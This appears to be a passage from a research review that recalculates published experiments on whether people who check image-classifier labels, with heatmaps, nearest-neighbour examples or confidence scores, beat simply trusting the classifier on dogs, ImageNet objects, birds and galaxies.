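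Most of the displays made people readier to accept a dog label, whether or not it was right. With the nearest neighbours, *h* rose by about four points, *r* fell by almost nine, and *d′* dropped slightly, to 0.39. The salient-object heatmap made people reject more labels. It often covered the whole dog or an irrelevant part of the scene, and Nguyen and colleagues think this poor quality was the reason. These participants caught the most errors of any group on dogs, but their *d′* was 0.46, practically the same as without a heatmap, so they had become stricter without getting better at recognising breeds.

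The content of the heatmaps seems to have had little effect on participants' accuracy. The researchers used three standard measures of how well each GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object. The highest correlation between any of these measures and participants' accuracy was 0.22, and all the correlations except those for GradCAM on ImageNet were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often gave the right verdict even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

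Newer networks do not necessarily provide clearer explanations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) asked 377 people to locate or describe the visual features that six newer networks respond to. The features of four general-purpose "foundation" models were harder to understand than those of a conventionally trained network of the same size. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last or second to last on each measure of actual understanding. The task differed from checking labels, but the result gives no reason to expect a 2026 network's heatmaps to be more useful to a checker.

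### From the balanced test to the natural mix

To estimate how people would do on ordinary outputs, the researchers multiplied the accuracy in each of the six groups of pictures by that group's share of the natural mix, and added up the results. For confidence only on ImageNet, with the shares given in the appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, the sum is:

| Group of outputs | Share of natural mix | Right verdicts | Contribution |
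|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 67.77% | 92.23% | 62.50 |
| Medium, correct | 7.91% | 88.78% | 7.02 |
| Hard, correct | 1.97% | 75.51% | 1.49 |
| Easy, wrong | 7.42% | 78.64% | 5.84 |
| Medium, wrong | 9.35% | 59.22% | 5.54 |
| Hard, wrong | 5.58% | 43.16% | 2.41 |

The total is the published estimate of 84.79%. The GradCAM group did best on ImageNet, with 88.77%. The paper's "AI-only" figure, for the machine alone, is 80.79%, so people appeared to gain between four and eight points. On dogs the machine's figure is 81.14%. People shown only the network's confidence reached 76.45%, nearly five points less, and only those shown nearest neighbours beat the machine, at 82.88%.

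Almost all of GradCAM's four-point lead over confidence only comes from the first row of the table, which dominates the sum. In that group, the percentages correspond to eight false rejections in 103 trials for people without a heatmap and two in 101 for people with GradCAM. Chance could easily account for this difference of six answers.

It also explains why readers can draw different conclusions from the experiment. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. Of the 47 that had a comparison group without explanations, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found harm in at least one, and 70% found no effect in at least one. Müller counts the ImageNet half of this experiment among those where heatmaps did not help. Over all test pictures, including the adversarial ones, average scores were nearly the same, at 72.4% with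 confidence only and 72.6% with GradCAM. The gain appears only after the reweighting and depends on so few answers that Müller's reading is safer.

The result for nearest neighbours on dogs is better supported. People shown no explanation wrongly rejected 16 of 120 easy, correct dog labels, while people shown neighbours wrongly rejected only three of 118. Easy, correct labels make up 71% of the natural mix. The neighbour group's readiness to accept labels lowered its score on the balanced test from 58.3% to 56.7%, but raised it by more than six points on the natural mix, where most labels are correct.

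### People and machine on the same pictures

The "AI-only" figures come from applying a confidence threshold of 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs. Trusting every output gives an accuracy of about 73.4% on ImageNet and 77.4% on dogs, judging by the scores at the lowest threshold tested, 0.05. Against that baseline, the confidence-only group would seem to gain eleven points on ImageNet instead of four, and to lose one point on dogs instead of five.

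Neither comparison is fair, though, because the figures for people and for the machine do not cover the same pictures. The bins leave out every output with a score from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.8. The estimates for people therefore represent 38,523 ImageNet pictures and 4,538 dog pictures, while the machine's figures cover nearly all of the roughly 48,000 and 5,900 available. The omitted pictures make up about a fifth of each set and are harder than the rest, although Nguyen and colleagues considered them too few to matter. The threshold is right on only about 65% of the omitted ImageNet pictures, by this report's calculation from the published tables.

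The same tables can be used for a comparison on the retained pictures alone. The trust-all rule's accuracy is the sum of the shares of correct outputs, which is 77.65% for ImageNet (67.77 + 7.91 + 1.97) and 82.50% for dogs. The threshold is right on all easy pictures and wrong on all hard ones, so only its accuracy on medium pictures has to be calculated. The paper lists the threshold's accuracy at steps of 0.05, and the change between steps shows how many more wrong than correct outputs lie between them. By this calculation, the threshold is right on about 56% of medium ImageNet pictures and 53% to 55% of medium dog pictures.

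| Policy | ImageNet, nearly all pictures | ImageNet, retained pictures | Dogs, nearly all pictures | Dogs, retained pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-all rule | 73.4% | 77.7%* | 77.4% | 82.5%* |
| Confidence threshold | 80.8% | 84.8%* | 81.1% | about 85%* |
| People, confidence only | – | 84.8% | – | 76.5% |
| People, GradCAM | – | 88.8% | – | 79.8%* |
| People, Extremal Perturbation | – | 88.0%* | – | 76.0%* |
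| People, salient-object heatmap | – | 86.9%* | – | 75.0%* |
| People, three nearest neighbours | – | 88.2%* | – | 82.9% |

*Own calculation from the paper's published accuracies and bin shares.

On ImageNet, the confidence-only group's four-point gain disappears, and the group and the threshold both score 84.8%. The group loses almost seven points on easy pictures, where the threshold makes no mistakes, but regains three points on medium pictures and four on hard ones, where the threshold is always wrong. People see something in the photographs that the score does not reflect, but they also overrule the score in many cases where it is reliable.

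The four groups with an explanation remain two to four points above the threshold. They include the salient-object group, whose heatmap contained no information about the classifier, so it is doubtful that insight into the network caused the improvement. The confidence-only group may have been unlucky, since its estimate has a standard error of about two points even if every trial counts as independent. The average over all five groups is 87.3%, which suggests that attentive lay people can improve a little on this threshold when they check everyday objects. All five groups did clearly better than trusting every output, by 7 to 11 points.

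On dogs, the nearest-neighbours group scored 82.9%, about two points below the threshold, whereas on everyday objects it scored above it. Its 0.4-point lead over trusting every label is far too small to distinguish from chance. The other four groups did 3 to 7 points worse than trusting every label. The researchers removed 71 dog pictures that the network had given a non-dog label, because participants could have rejected these at a glance. This put participants at a disadvantage, but the pictures were only 1.2% of the available dogs, so even rejecting all of them would have improved participants' results relative to trusting every label by only about a point.

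On the natural mix of retained ImageNet pictures, the confidence-only group accepted 91.5% of correct outputs and rejected 61.7% of wrong ones. These rates are better than on the balanced test because easy pictures are more common, and they give a break-even accuracy of 87.8%. On dogs, the break-even accuracy was 71%. ResNet-34's accuracy was below break-even on ImageNet and above it on dogs, so the same check helped on ImageNet and hurt on dogs.

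Networks have since passed both. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured 90.1% accuracy for the classifier EVA-02 on 625 ImageNet classes, which leave out most wild animals that only specialists can tell apart. If people accepted its correct outputs and rejected its wrong ones at the same rates as the confidence-only group, they would be right about 88.5% of the time, slightly less often than if they accepted every output. At the GradCAM group's rates, they would still do better than by accepting every output. Either set of rates may not apply to EVA-02, since it makes different mistakes.

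### Why dogs were harder

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the contrast to familiarity. About half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, many of them everyday objects, whereas few lay people know 120 breeds of dog. Participants were indeed more familiar with the ImageNet classes. When asked before each trial whether they knew the class, those in the confidence-only groups said yes in 80% of ImageNet trials and 42% of dog trials.

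But knowing the class made little difference within either dataset. On ImageNet, participants were between 0.5 and 6.4 points more accurate on classes they knew, depending on the display. On dogs, they ranged from about half a point more accurate on known breeds to two points less accurate. If familiarity were the main cause, people should have done much better on the breeds they knew. "Knowing" a breed may often have meant only having heard its name.

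Similarity between the classes explains the results at least as well as unfamiliarity with dog breeds. After the 71 non-dog labels were removed, every wrong label in the dog test named another breed, often a similar one. A participant may know what a malamute is and still accept "malamute" as the label for an Eskimo dog. Many of the ImageNet errors take no special knowledge to spot, such as a chameleon labeled as a stick insect. The disadvantage on dogs is also greatest where the network is unsure or confidently wrong. Participants whose only aid was the network's confidence score rejected 67% of the easy dog errors, 33% of the medium ones and 26% of the hard ones.

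One difficulty specific to ImageNet is that its reference labels are sometimes doubtful. When people with nearest neighbours gave a "wrong" verdict on a misclassified picture from the medium bin, the researchers found the reference label debatable in about 63% of cases. One picture shows a spider in the foreground, but its official label is "spider web". For this reason, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) used corrected ImageNet labels for a similar test.

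### Adversarial pictures

The test also included 150 adversarial pictures per dataset. The researchers changed each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255 and kept only those pictures that still fooled the network after being saved as ordinary image files. They mixed these with the natural photographs and did not tell participants that some had been altered.

Trusting every output scores 0% on such a set because all the labels are false. On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours rejected 75% of the false labels, and people shown only the classifier's confidence rejected about 71%. On dogs, people shown neighbours rejected roughly 58%, and people shown only confidence rejected roughly 68%. (The last three figures are calculated here from the published averages.) The neighbours of a collie labelled "Shetland sheepdog", for example, are Shetland sheepdogs, which look much like small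 collies and make the false label more convincing.

These figures are not evidence for human checks as a general policy. When every label is wrong, false rejections are impossible, and a person who rejected everything would score 100%. Over the whole test, two thirds of the outputs were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 67%, more than any of the five dog groups, which scored between 57% and 62%. Participants could not have known this, and the same strategy would do very badly on the natural mix.

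Nguyen and colleagues also change the comparison with the machine for adversarial pictures. Until then, "AI-only" had meant accepting or rejecting the network's labels by a confidence threshold. Here they assume it is 0% accurate, which is true of the labels but not of the threshold. They divided the adversarial pictures into easy, medium and hard as before. If they used the same limits, the easy third had scores below 0.3, and the threshold would have rejected all of these and part of the medium third. It would have accepted the hard third, where the attack had produced scores of 0.8 or more, and a serious attacker would presumably aim for such scores.

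People caught these artificial errors more often than the network's natural ones, especially on dogs. There, the confidence-only group rejected about 68% of the artificial errors and 42% of the natural ones. The reason isn't clear, because the false labels were usually close to the truth in both cases. But a test that relies on adversarial pictures would probably overestimate how many natural errors a checker can find.

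### The eleven experts

Finally, the researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five used GradCAM and six used nearest neighbours:

| Display | Natural photographs | Adversarial pictures | Average score per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 67.3% (70 of 104) | 69.6% (32 of 46) | 68.0% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 78.4% (91 of 116) | 73.4% (47 of 64) | 76.7% |

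Nguyen and colleagues conclude that nearest neighbours are considerably more useful to experts than GradCAM. With so few experts, the gap is uncertain, and without a confidence-only group there is no way to tell whether either display helped. The participants were also experts on neural networks, with no particular knowledge of the birds or cooking pots in the pictures. Lay participants had averaged 72.6% with GradCAM and 76.1% with neighbours, so understanding how the explanations worked gave the experts no visible advantage in judging the labels.

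## Experiments with bird species: better rejection, worse totals

Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen, who had worked on the dog-breed test, later looked with new colleagues for explanations that would help people reject wrong labels when the classes look alike. Between 2022 and 2024, they published three experiments with bird photographs from CUB. Some of the new displays led people to reject more of the wrong labels, but also more of the correct ones. All three experiments used balanced tests, in which about half the labels are wrong, but the classifiers were actually right 83% to 89% of the time. At that accuracy, eight of the ten groups of participants would have done worse than if they had accepted every label.

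### Matching a beak with a beak

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) covers four classifiers that share most of their components. The first is an ordinary ResNet-50, which gives a label and a confidence score. The second, kNN (for "*k* nearest neighbours"), finds the 20 training pictures most similar to the test picture as a whole. It outputs the most common species among the 20 and uses that species' share of them as the confidence score.

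The other two, CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, compare parts of pictures. CHM-Corr works like this:

1. Take the 50 training pictures that kNN considers most similar.
2. Divide the test picture into a grid of 7 by 7 squares and find the matching place in each of the 50, for example the beak that corresponds to a beak.
3. Keep the five most similar pairs among the squares that matter most, and add up their similarities.
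4. Sort the 50 pictures by this total. The most common species among the new top 20 is the output.

EMD-Corr also relies on five pairs of squares but finds them with a different measure of distance.

For all three neighbour-based classifiers, the explanation was up to five training pictures of the predicted species. With CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, coloured boxes also marked the matching parts. Two more groups saw the pictures these two classifiers had chosen without the boxes, making six displays in all.

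The researchers recruited 355 lay participants for the bird test, about 60 per display, and admitted only people who answered five entry questions correctly. Each participant judged 30 labels and, before each one, saw six pictures of the species the classifier had named. The labels came from a random sample of 300 correct and 300 wrong outputs for each display.

CHM-Corr users got the best score, 69.7%. They rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without an explanation and 33.2% for people who saw kNN's neighbours. In one case, a classifier mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's display rejected it.

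As with the dog breeds in 2021, neighbours from the predicted class can make a wrong label look right. If the network labels a phoebe a flycatcher, the participant sees the most phoebe-like flycatchers available and no phoebes. In cases where all the kNN users were fooled and all the CHM-Corr users were right, the researchers also found that kNN's five pictures resembled each other more than CHM-Corr's did. More varied pictures give the participant more chances to notice a difference. The researchers suspect that participants also became doubtful when the boxes marked background instead of the bird.

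However, CHM-Corr users accepted fewer of the correct labels, 86.0% compared with 89.9% for users who saw no explanation. When most users rejected a correct label, a distinctive feature of the bird, such as a field sparrow's belly stripes, was often hidden in the picture.

### The same answers at the classifiers' real accuracy

The 2021 experiment had sorted its pictures into bins of difficulty, so a recalculation had to weight every bin separately. Here the researchers drew correct and wrong outputs at random, and the two rates and the base accuracy are enough. For CHM-Corr, which is right on 83.27% of CUB's test pictures, the natural mix gives

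0.8327 × 85.99% + 0.1673 × 53.45% = 71.60% + 8.94% = 80.5%

The published text gives no correct-acceptance rate for kNN users, but it follows from their score. On a balanced test the score is the average of *h* and *r*, so *h* = 2 × 64.75% − 33.22% = 96.28%. With kNN's base accuracy of 85.46%,

0.8546 × 96.28% + 0.1454 × 33.22% = 82.28% + 4.83% = 87.1%

The group worst at rejecting errors would thus have done better than the trust-all rule by 1.7 points, and the group best at it would have done worse than the rule by 2.7 points. Both differences assume that *h* and *r* would stay the same if most labels were correct. If all answers are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

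| Display | *h* | *r* | Balanced score | Trust-all rule | People, natural mix* | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (ResNet-50) | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| kNN neighbours | 96.3%* | 33.2% | 64.8% | 85.5% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 84.9% | 50.3%* | 67.6% | 85.0% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
| EMD-Corr, without boxes | 92.9%* | 35.4%* | 64.1% | 85.0% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
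| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| CHM-Corr, without boxes | 92.7%* | 38.8%* | 65.7% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 85.5% |

*Own calculation from the published scores, acceptance rates and base accuracies.

The order changes because the two tests weight the same rates differently. A balanced test weights *h* and *r* equally, but when a classifier is right 85% of the time, a point of *h* counts almost six times as much as a point of *r*. CHM-Corr users rejected 20 more of every hundred wrong labels than kNN users did, but also 10 more of every hundred correct ones. These rates give CHM-Corr users a higher score than kNN users on a balanced test, but a lower one when the classifier is right more than about 66% of the time.

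Adding boxes to CHM-Corr's neighbours led people to reject almost 15 points more of the wrong labels and almost 7 points more of the correct ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, *d′*, was about 1.17 with or without boxes (by the same kind of calculation). For EMD-Corr, it was 1.09 without boxes and 1.04 with them. So the boxes seem mainly to have made people stricter. Being stricter improves scores on a balanced test when people start out too lenient for it, as every group did. The kNN users had the highest *d′*, about 1.35, but they judged a different classifier's outputs, which may have been easier.

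This also casts doubt on the researchers' description of the kNN display as poorly "trust-calibrated". On the balanced test, where only half the labels were correct, kNN users accepted 81.5% of them, which looks like too much trust. But CHM-Corr users also accepted too many, at 66.3%. On the natural mix, where 83% of the classifier's labels were correct, CHM-Corr users would have accepted about 79%. Users who accept correct and incorrect labels at the same rates in both settings can therefore be too trusting in the experiment and slightly too suspicious in ordinary use.

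None of the six groups would have beaten a confidence threshold, although they all saw the confidence score. The kNN group came close, with 87.1% against the threshold's 87.4%. A threshold also does better than CHM-Corr users if the aim is a smaller set of more reliable labels. On the natural mix, CHM-Corr users would keep 79% of the labels, and 90.2% of those would be right. A threshold of 0.50 keeps 81%, and 91.8% of those are right.

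When both are scored on the natural mix, people who check everything are less accurate than the threshold on birds but more accurate on the everyday objects in ImageNet. On ImageNet, people who checked the outputs of the four classifiers would have been right 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 85% to 86% for the thresholds and 82% to 83% for the trust-all rule. The 2022 study concludes that people are less accurate on both, but it compares their scores on a balanced test with the threshold's score on the natural mix. As in 2021, checking helps with everyday objects but not with classes that lay people can hardly tell apart.

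### Letting people steer the classifier

With a fixed explanation, a participant who has doubts cannot investigate further. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues therefore built CHM-Corr++, described in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* (2024). It lets a person choose which squares of the picture CHM-Corr compares, then shows the resulting label and neighbours. In one example, CHM-Corr mislabelled a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only squares from the body, and changed its answer to "cardinal" when a user added the beak. The participant still has to accept or reject the original label, but can first see whether the label changes when CHM-Corr compares different squares.

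The 18 participants were mostly graduate students in machine learning. They made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20. The fixed display was used for 28 batches and the interactive one for 42. With the interactive display, participants asked for a new prediction about twice per picture.

| | Fixed display | Interactive display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.1% | 59.4% |
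| Published score | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Natural mix, CHM-Corr at 83.27%* | 81.0% | 82.2% |

*Own calculation: 0.8327 × 85.21% + 0.1673 × 60.13% = 81.0%, and 0.8327 × 86.79% + 0.1673 × 59.39% = 82.2%.

The difference of 0.9 points between the published scores was not significant (p = 0.75), but the experiment was too small to show that steering is useless. Given the spread between batches, the effect could be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about six. This range treats all batches as independent, and it probably understates the uncertainty because some participants did several. On the natural mix, both groups would have scored below the trust-all rule, one by about two points and the other by about one.

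Participants treated a change in the label under steering as a sign of error. They accepted 91% of correct labels that stayed the same but only 75% of those that changed, and they rejected 53% of wrong labels that stayed the same and 62% to 65% of those that changed. These averages imply that roughly a quarter of the correct labels changed, compared with somewhere between a half and three quarters of the wrong ones, so a change was two to three times as common among wrong labels. That is a good reason to reject a changed label on a balanced test, where half the labels are wrong. But with CHM-Corr's real odds of 5 to 1 in favor of a correct label, a changed label would still be right about two times in three, and a participant without other evidence should accept it.

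The researchers suggest that steering added little because most CUB pictures show a single, well-centred, clearly visible bird, so the classifier was usually already using the right part of the image. Steering might be more useful in cluttered scenes. Steering also cannot help if the right species is missing from the 50 candidates, since CHM-Corr only reorders those.

### One example from each likely species

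The third experiment used a display called *PCNN*, short for "probable-class nearest neighbours". It shows one picture from each of the classifier's five most likely species, instead of five pictures of the predicted species. If the bird is a tern, pictures of five kinds of tern make their similarity clear and let the participant look for the best match. Someone who saw only Caspian terns might not know that other terns look almost the same.

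The display usually includes the right species. The underlying ResNet-50 ranked it among the five most likely in 97.5% of all test pictures and, as calculated from the same table, in about 82% of those the network got wrong.

The researchers first used these neighbours to improve the classifier. They trained a second network, the comparator, to estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 whether two pictures show the same species. The comparator scored the test picture against the nearest training picture from each of the ten most likely species, and the researchers multiplied the classifier's confidence in each species by that score. For one picture of a lazuli bunting, ResNet-50 gave 57% to "indigo bunting", 24% to "blue grosbeak" and 16% to "lazuli bunting". The comparator's scores were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98, which made the products 0, 0.09 and 0.16 and moved the right answer to the top. This step raised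 accuracy on CUB from 85.83% to 88.59%.

Sixty volunteers from the researchers' university then judged the outputs of this improved classifier. Of these, 33 saw examples of the predicted species only, and 27 saw the probable-class display. They took no entry test, unlike the participants in 2022.

| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
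| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Published score | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Natural mix, classifier at 88.59%* | 83.2% | 76.3% |

*Own calculation: 0.8859 × 90.99% + 0.1141 × 22.28% = 83.2%, and 0.8859 × 79.78% + 0.1141 × 49.31% = 76.3%.

The new display more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, and their score rose by ten points. About two of those points come from uneven sampling, because the group shown only the predicted species happened to see more wrong labels (525) than correct ones (465). When correct and wrong labels are weighted equally, the gain is about eight points.

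On the natural mix, this becomes a loss of almost seven points. Catching more errors adds 0.1141 × 27.0, or 3.1 points, but rejecting more correct outputs subtracts 0.8859 × 11.2, or 9.9 points. Both groups fall well short of the 88.59% that a user would get by accepting everything. Both have a break-even accuracy of about 71%, so for a classifier this good, checking with either display isn't worthwhile if all mistakes are equally bad.

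The probable-class display made people better at telling correct labels from wrong ones, as well as more suspicious. Their *d′* rose from about 0.58 to 0.82, whereas the boxes in the 2022 study had left it unchanged. But at 88.59% accuracy, someone with a *d′* of 0.82 would gain only about 0.05 points over the trust-all rule, even with an ideal cut-off for rejecting. The comparator had already corrected many mistakes that a side-by-side comparison could reveal, which may also have made the task harder, since people had to find the ones that were left.

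The PCNN paper's introduction overstates how often people in the 2022 study accepted wrong labels when they saw neighbours from the predicted species. It gives 81.5%, but the table it cites lists 81.53% as kNN users' acceptance rate for all labels, correct and wrong together. They accepted 66.8% of the wrong ones, which is still high enough to support the argument.

### Do explanations make people believe the machine?

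Several of these results suggest that an explanation can persuade people whether or not the label is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined this with four kinds of explanation for bird classifiers, hiding the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. For each kind, fifty people saw one output at a time and said how confident they were that it was right.

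| Explanation | Correct outputs believed | Wrong outputs believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap of evidence from small regions) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet (regions matched with stored image patches) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (a series of such matches, arranged as a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every explanation, people believed most of the wrong outputs, and with GradCAM and ProtoTree they believed wrong outputs almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, their study had no group without explanations, because without names or explanations people would have had no basis for judging the outputs. The table therefore shows that these explanations were poor evidence, but not that they made people more trusting.

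In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. With GradCAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right and 26% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for random guessing. But when the classifier was wrong, they could still identify its choice 54% of the time, so the heatmaps apparently conveyed the classifier's choice better than the correct species. Participants in the various studies still wanted explanations, and would switch to a classifier without them only if it was, on average, 6 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

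*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) included the missing comparison, though with texts instead of pictures. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. An AI suggested an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the suggestion.

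For beer reviews and admission-test questions, explaining only the suggested answer led people to accept more of the AI's answers in general, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With book reviews, however, people who saw such explanations did about five points better on the AI's mistakes. Most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think participants who noticed them may have learned to rely on the AI less. In a pilot study, people over-relied on the AI less when it explained its two most likely answers instead of one, which fits the later result with several likely bird species.

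None of the explanations significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing the confidence alone. But on beer reviews, people who saw the AI's suggestion and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. This AI was about as accurate as the bird classifiers, and the researchers did not balance right and wrong suggestions, so the five-point gain over the AI needs no recalculation. However, participants could judge a review without help, whereas few lay people can name a flycatcher. There were also only two possible answers, so correctly rejecting "positive" supplied the right label. The conditions were also favourable because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI would be about as accurate as people, and participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

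An explanation can also be wrong when the label is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* with 136 people of varying expertise in birds. Participants named the species in 12 pictures, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion and an explanation, which was either a sentence or three example pictures. The suggestion and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and each of the four combinations was used for three pictures. In one case, the AI correctly recognised a Nashville warbler but showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart as its examples.

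The researchers found that incorrect explanations and people's expertise both affected how people relied on the AI and how well the two did together. When a person is accepting or rejecting labels, an explanation that doesn't match the label is a likely cause of false rejections, which matter most when the classifier is usually right. But a mismatched explanation could sometimes help. When the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, its three examples were all Tennessee warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect because it did not fit the AI's suggestion, but it pointed to the right answer.

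### The case for balanced tests

Researchers keep using the balanced score even though it can be so misleading. CHM-Corr++ gives the simple reason that balancing follows earlier studies and means that guessing scores 50%. Kim and colleagues give a more substantial reason. They regard telling correct from incorrect predictions as a crucial function of explanations, and a test needs enough errors to measure it. If a classifier is right 88.59% of the time, a participant who judges 30 random outputs will see only about three or four wrong ones. A balanced test provides 15 and measures *r* much more precisely for the same effort. On a natural mix, someone who accepted everything without looking would also score 88.59%, regardless of their ability to spot errors.

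Balanced tests also suit uses where a missed error is serious. With the PCNN classifier and the two groups' rates, the five-species display beats both the predicted-species display and accepting every label once accepting a wrong label is about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Below a ratio of about 3.1, accepting every label is best. An app that identifies garden birds probably falls below that ratio, while a survey that triggers protection measures for a rare species may well be above it. The five-species display is also better for a user who discards rejected labels. This user would keep 76% of the labels, of which 92.4% would be right, compared with 89% of the labels and 90.1% right for the predicted-species display.

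The balanced design measures *h* and *r* well, but averaging them is a weakness because it assumes that half of all labels are wrong. Anyone who knows both rates can apply the base accuracy and stakes of their own case, as done here.

That calculation still assumes that people would accept correct labels and reject wrong ones at the same rates when errors are rare. In the experiments, about half the labels participants saw were wrong. If this made them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use, the calculated losses for CHM-Corr and PCNN users are too large.

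## Experiments that vary the network's accuracy and displayed confidence

The break-even formula treats *h* and *r* as fixed, but people may check differently when errors are rare. Most research on visual search suggests they would catch fewer errors and reject fewer correct labels, but a 2026 experiment with pictures of galaxies suggests the opposite.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a rough imitation of baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed was about four times as high when 1% of the pictures contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, it is largely a shift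 in criterion, meaning that people want more evidence before they report a target. They also give up searching sooner, and they usually raise fewer false alarms.

For someone checking labels, the target is a wrong label. As the network improves, *r* should therefore fall, which removes some of the benefit of checking, and the false-rejection rate should fall as well, which removes some of the harm. If *r* falls by Δr and the false-rejection rate by Δf, the check does better than the fixed-rate formula predicts when

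a·Δf > (1 − a)·Δr

At a base accuracy of 90%, avoiding one more false rejection per hundred correct labels makes up for missing nine more of every hundred errors. Figures from a laboratory search task in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* show how this can work out:

| | Target in 50% of pictures | Target in 10% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found (as *r*) | 58% | 40% |
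| False alarms (as 1 − *h*) | 2% | 0.4% |
| Break-even accuracy* | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| Gain over trust-all rule at 90% accuracy* | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Gain over trust-all rule at 99% accuracy* | −1.4 points | 0.0 points |

*Own calculation, treating a wrong label as the target.

At 90% the two changes almost cancel out. At 99% the rates from the balanced test predict a loss, while the rates measured with rarer targets predict a tie. People in this task raised few false alarms to begin with, but the bird checkers wrongly rejected 4% to 20% of correct labels, so most of them had more to gain from becoming less suspicious.

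Adding more checkers does not necessarily catch the errors that individual checkers miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's answers reduced errors in almost every other case but did not reduce these misses, because a majority vote among people who usually miss the target will usually miss it too.

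The effect may partly depend on the procedure. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that such misses are easy to reduce. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier work had found that correct marks improve people's performance and incorrect ones worsen it. Participants who searched the image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw both at once, and raised no more false alarms. Someone checking labels could likewise look at the bird before seeing the label, although the experiments with dogs and birds did not include this step.

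### The opposite result with galaxies

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when most of the difficult cases a classifier passes to a person belong to one class. Their 226 online participants sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without being told whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of both, and the other two saw a 90:10 mix.

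| Share of smooth galaxies | Smooth galaxies sorted correctly | Non-smooth galaxies sorted correctly | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 65%* | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 78%* | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |

*Own calculation from the other published figures.

People did worst on whichever class was common. At the balanced group's rates, they would have answered about 73% correctly on a set with 90% smooth galaxies, but they scored eight points lower.

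Pesenti and colleagues suspect a "test-taker's effect", in which students who have ticked the same answer many times in a row begin to doubt it because they expect the answers on a test to vary. In both unbalanced groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong the longer the run had been. The balanced group did not show this pattern. The researchers regard this analysis as exploratory.

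A checker who expects more errors than there are could do the same, and start rejecting correct labels after accepting twenty in a row. Then *h* would fall as the network improved, and the losses calculated for the bird experiments would be too small instead of too large.

Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes two reliable and opposite effects of rarity, which can make people either less or more willing to report a target. When people do not know in advance how common targets are, the direction of the effect can depend on whether they learn after each trial if they were right. People who check labels for work or as a hobby seldom get such feedback, so it would be unwise to rely on the classic effect to protect correct labels. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that the cases they receive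 may be unevenly distributed. For label checkers, the equivalent would be telling them the network's base accuracy.

### Error rates and opinions of a digit reader

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, varied the error rate of a real image classifier that reads handwritten digits. In one experiment, 3%, 30% or 60% of the readings that participants saw were wrong, and in another, 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% were. The 349 participants rated how correct each reading was on a scale from 1 to 5, and later rated their trust in the system. They did not accept or reject any readings, so the experiments measured only their opinions.

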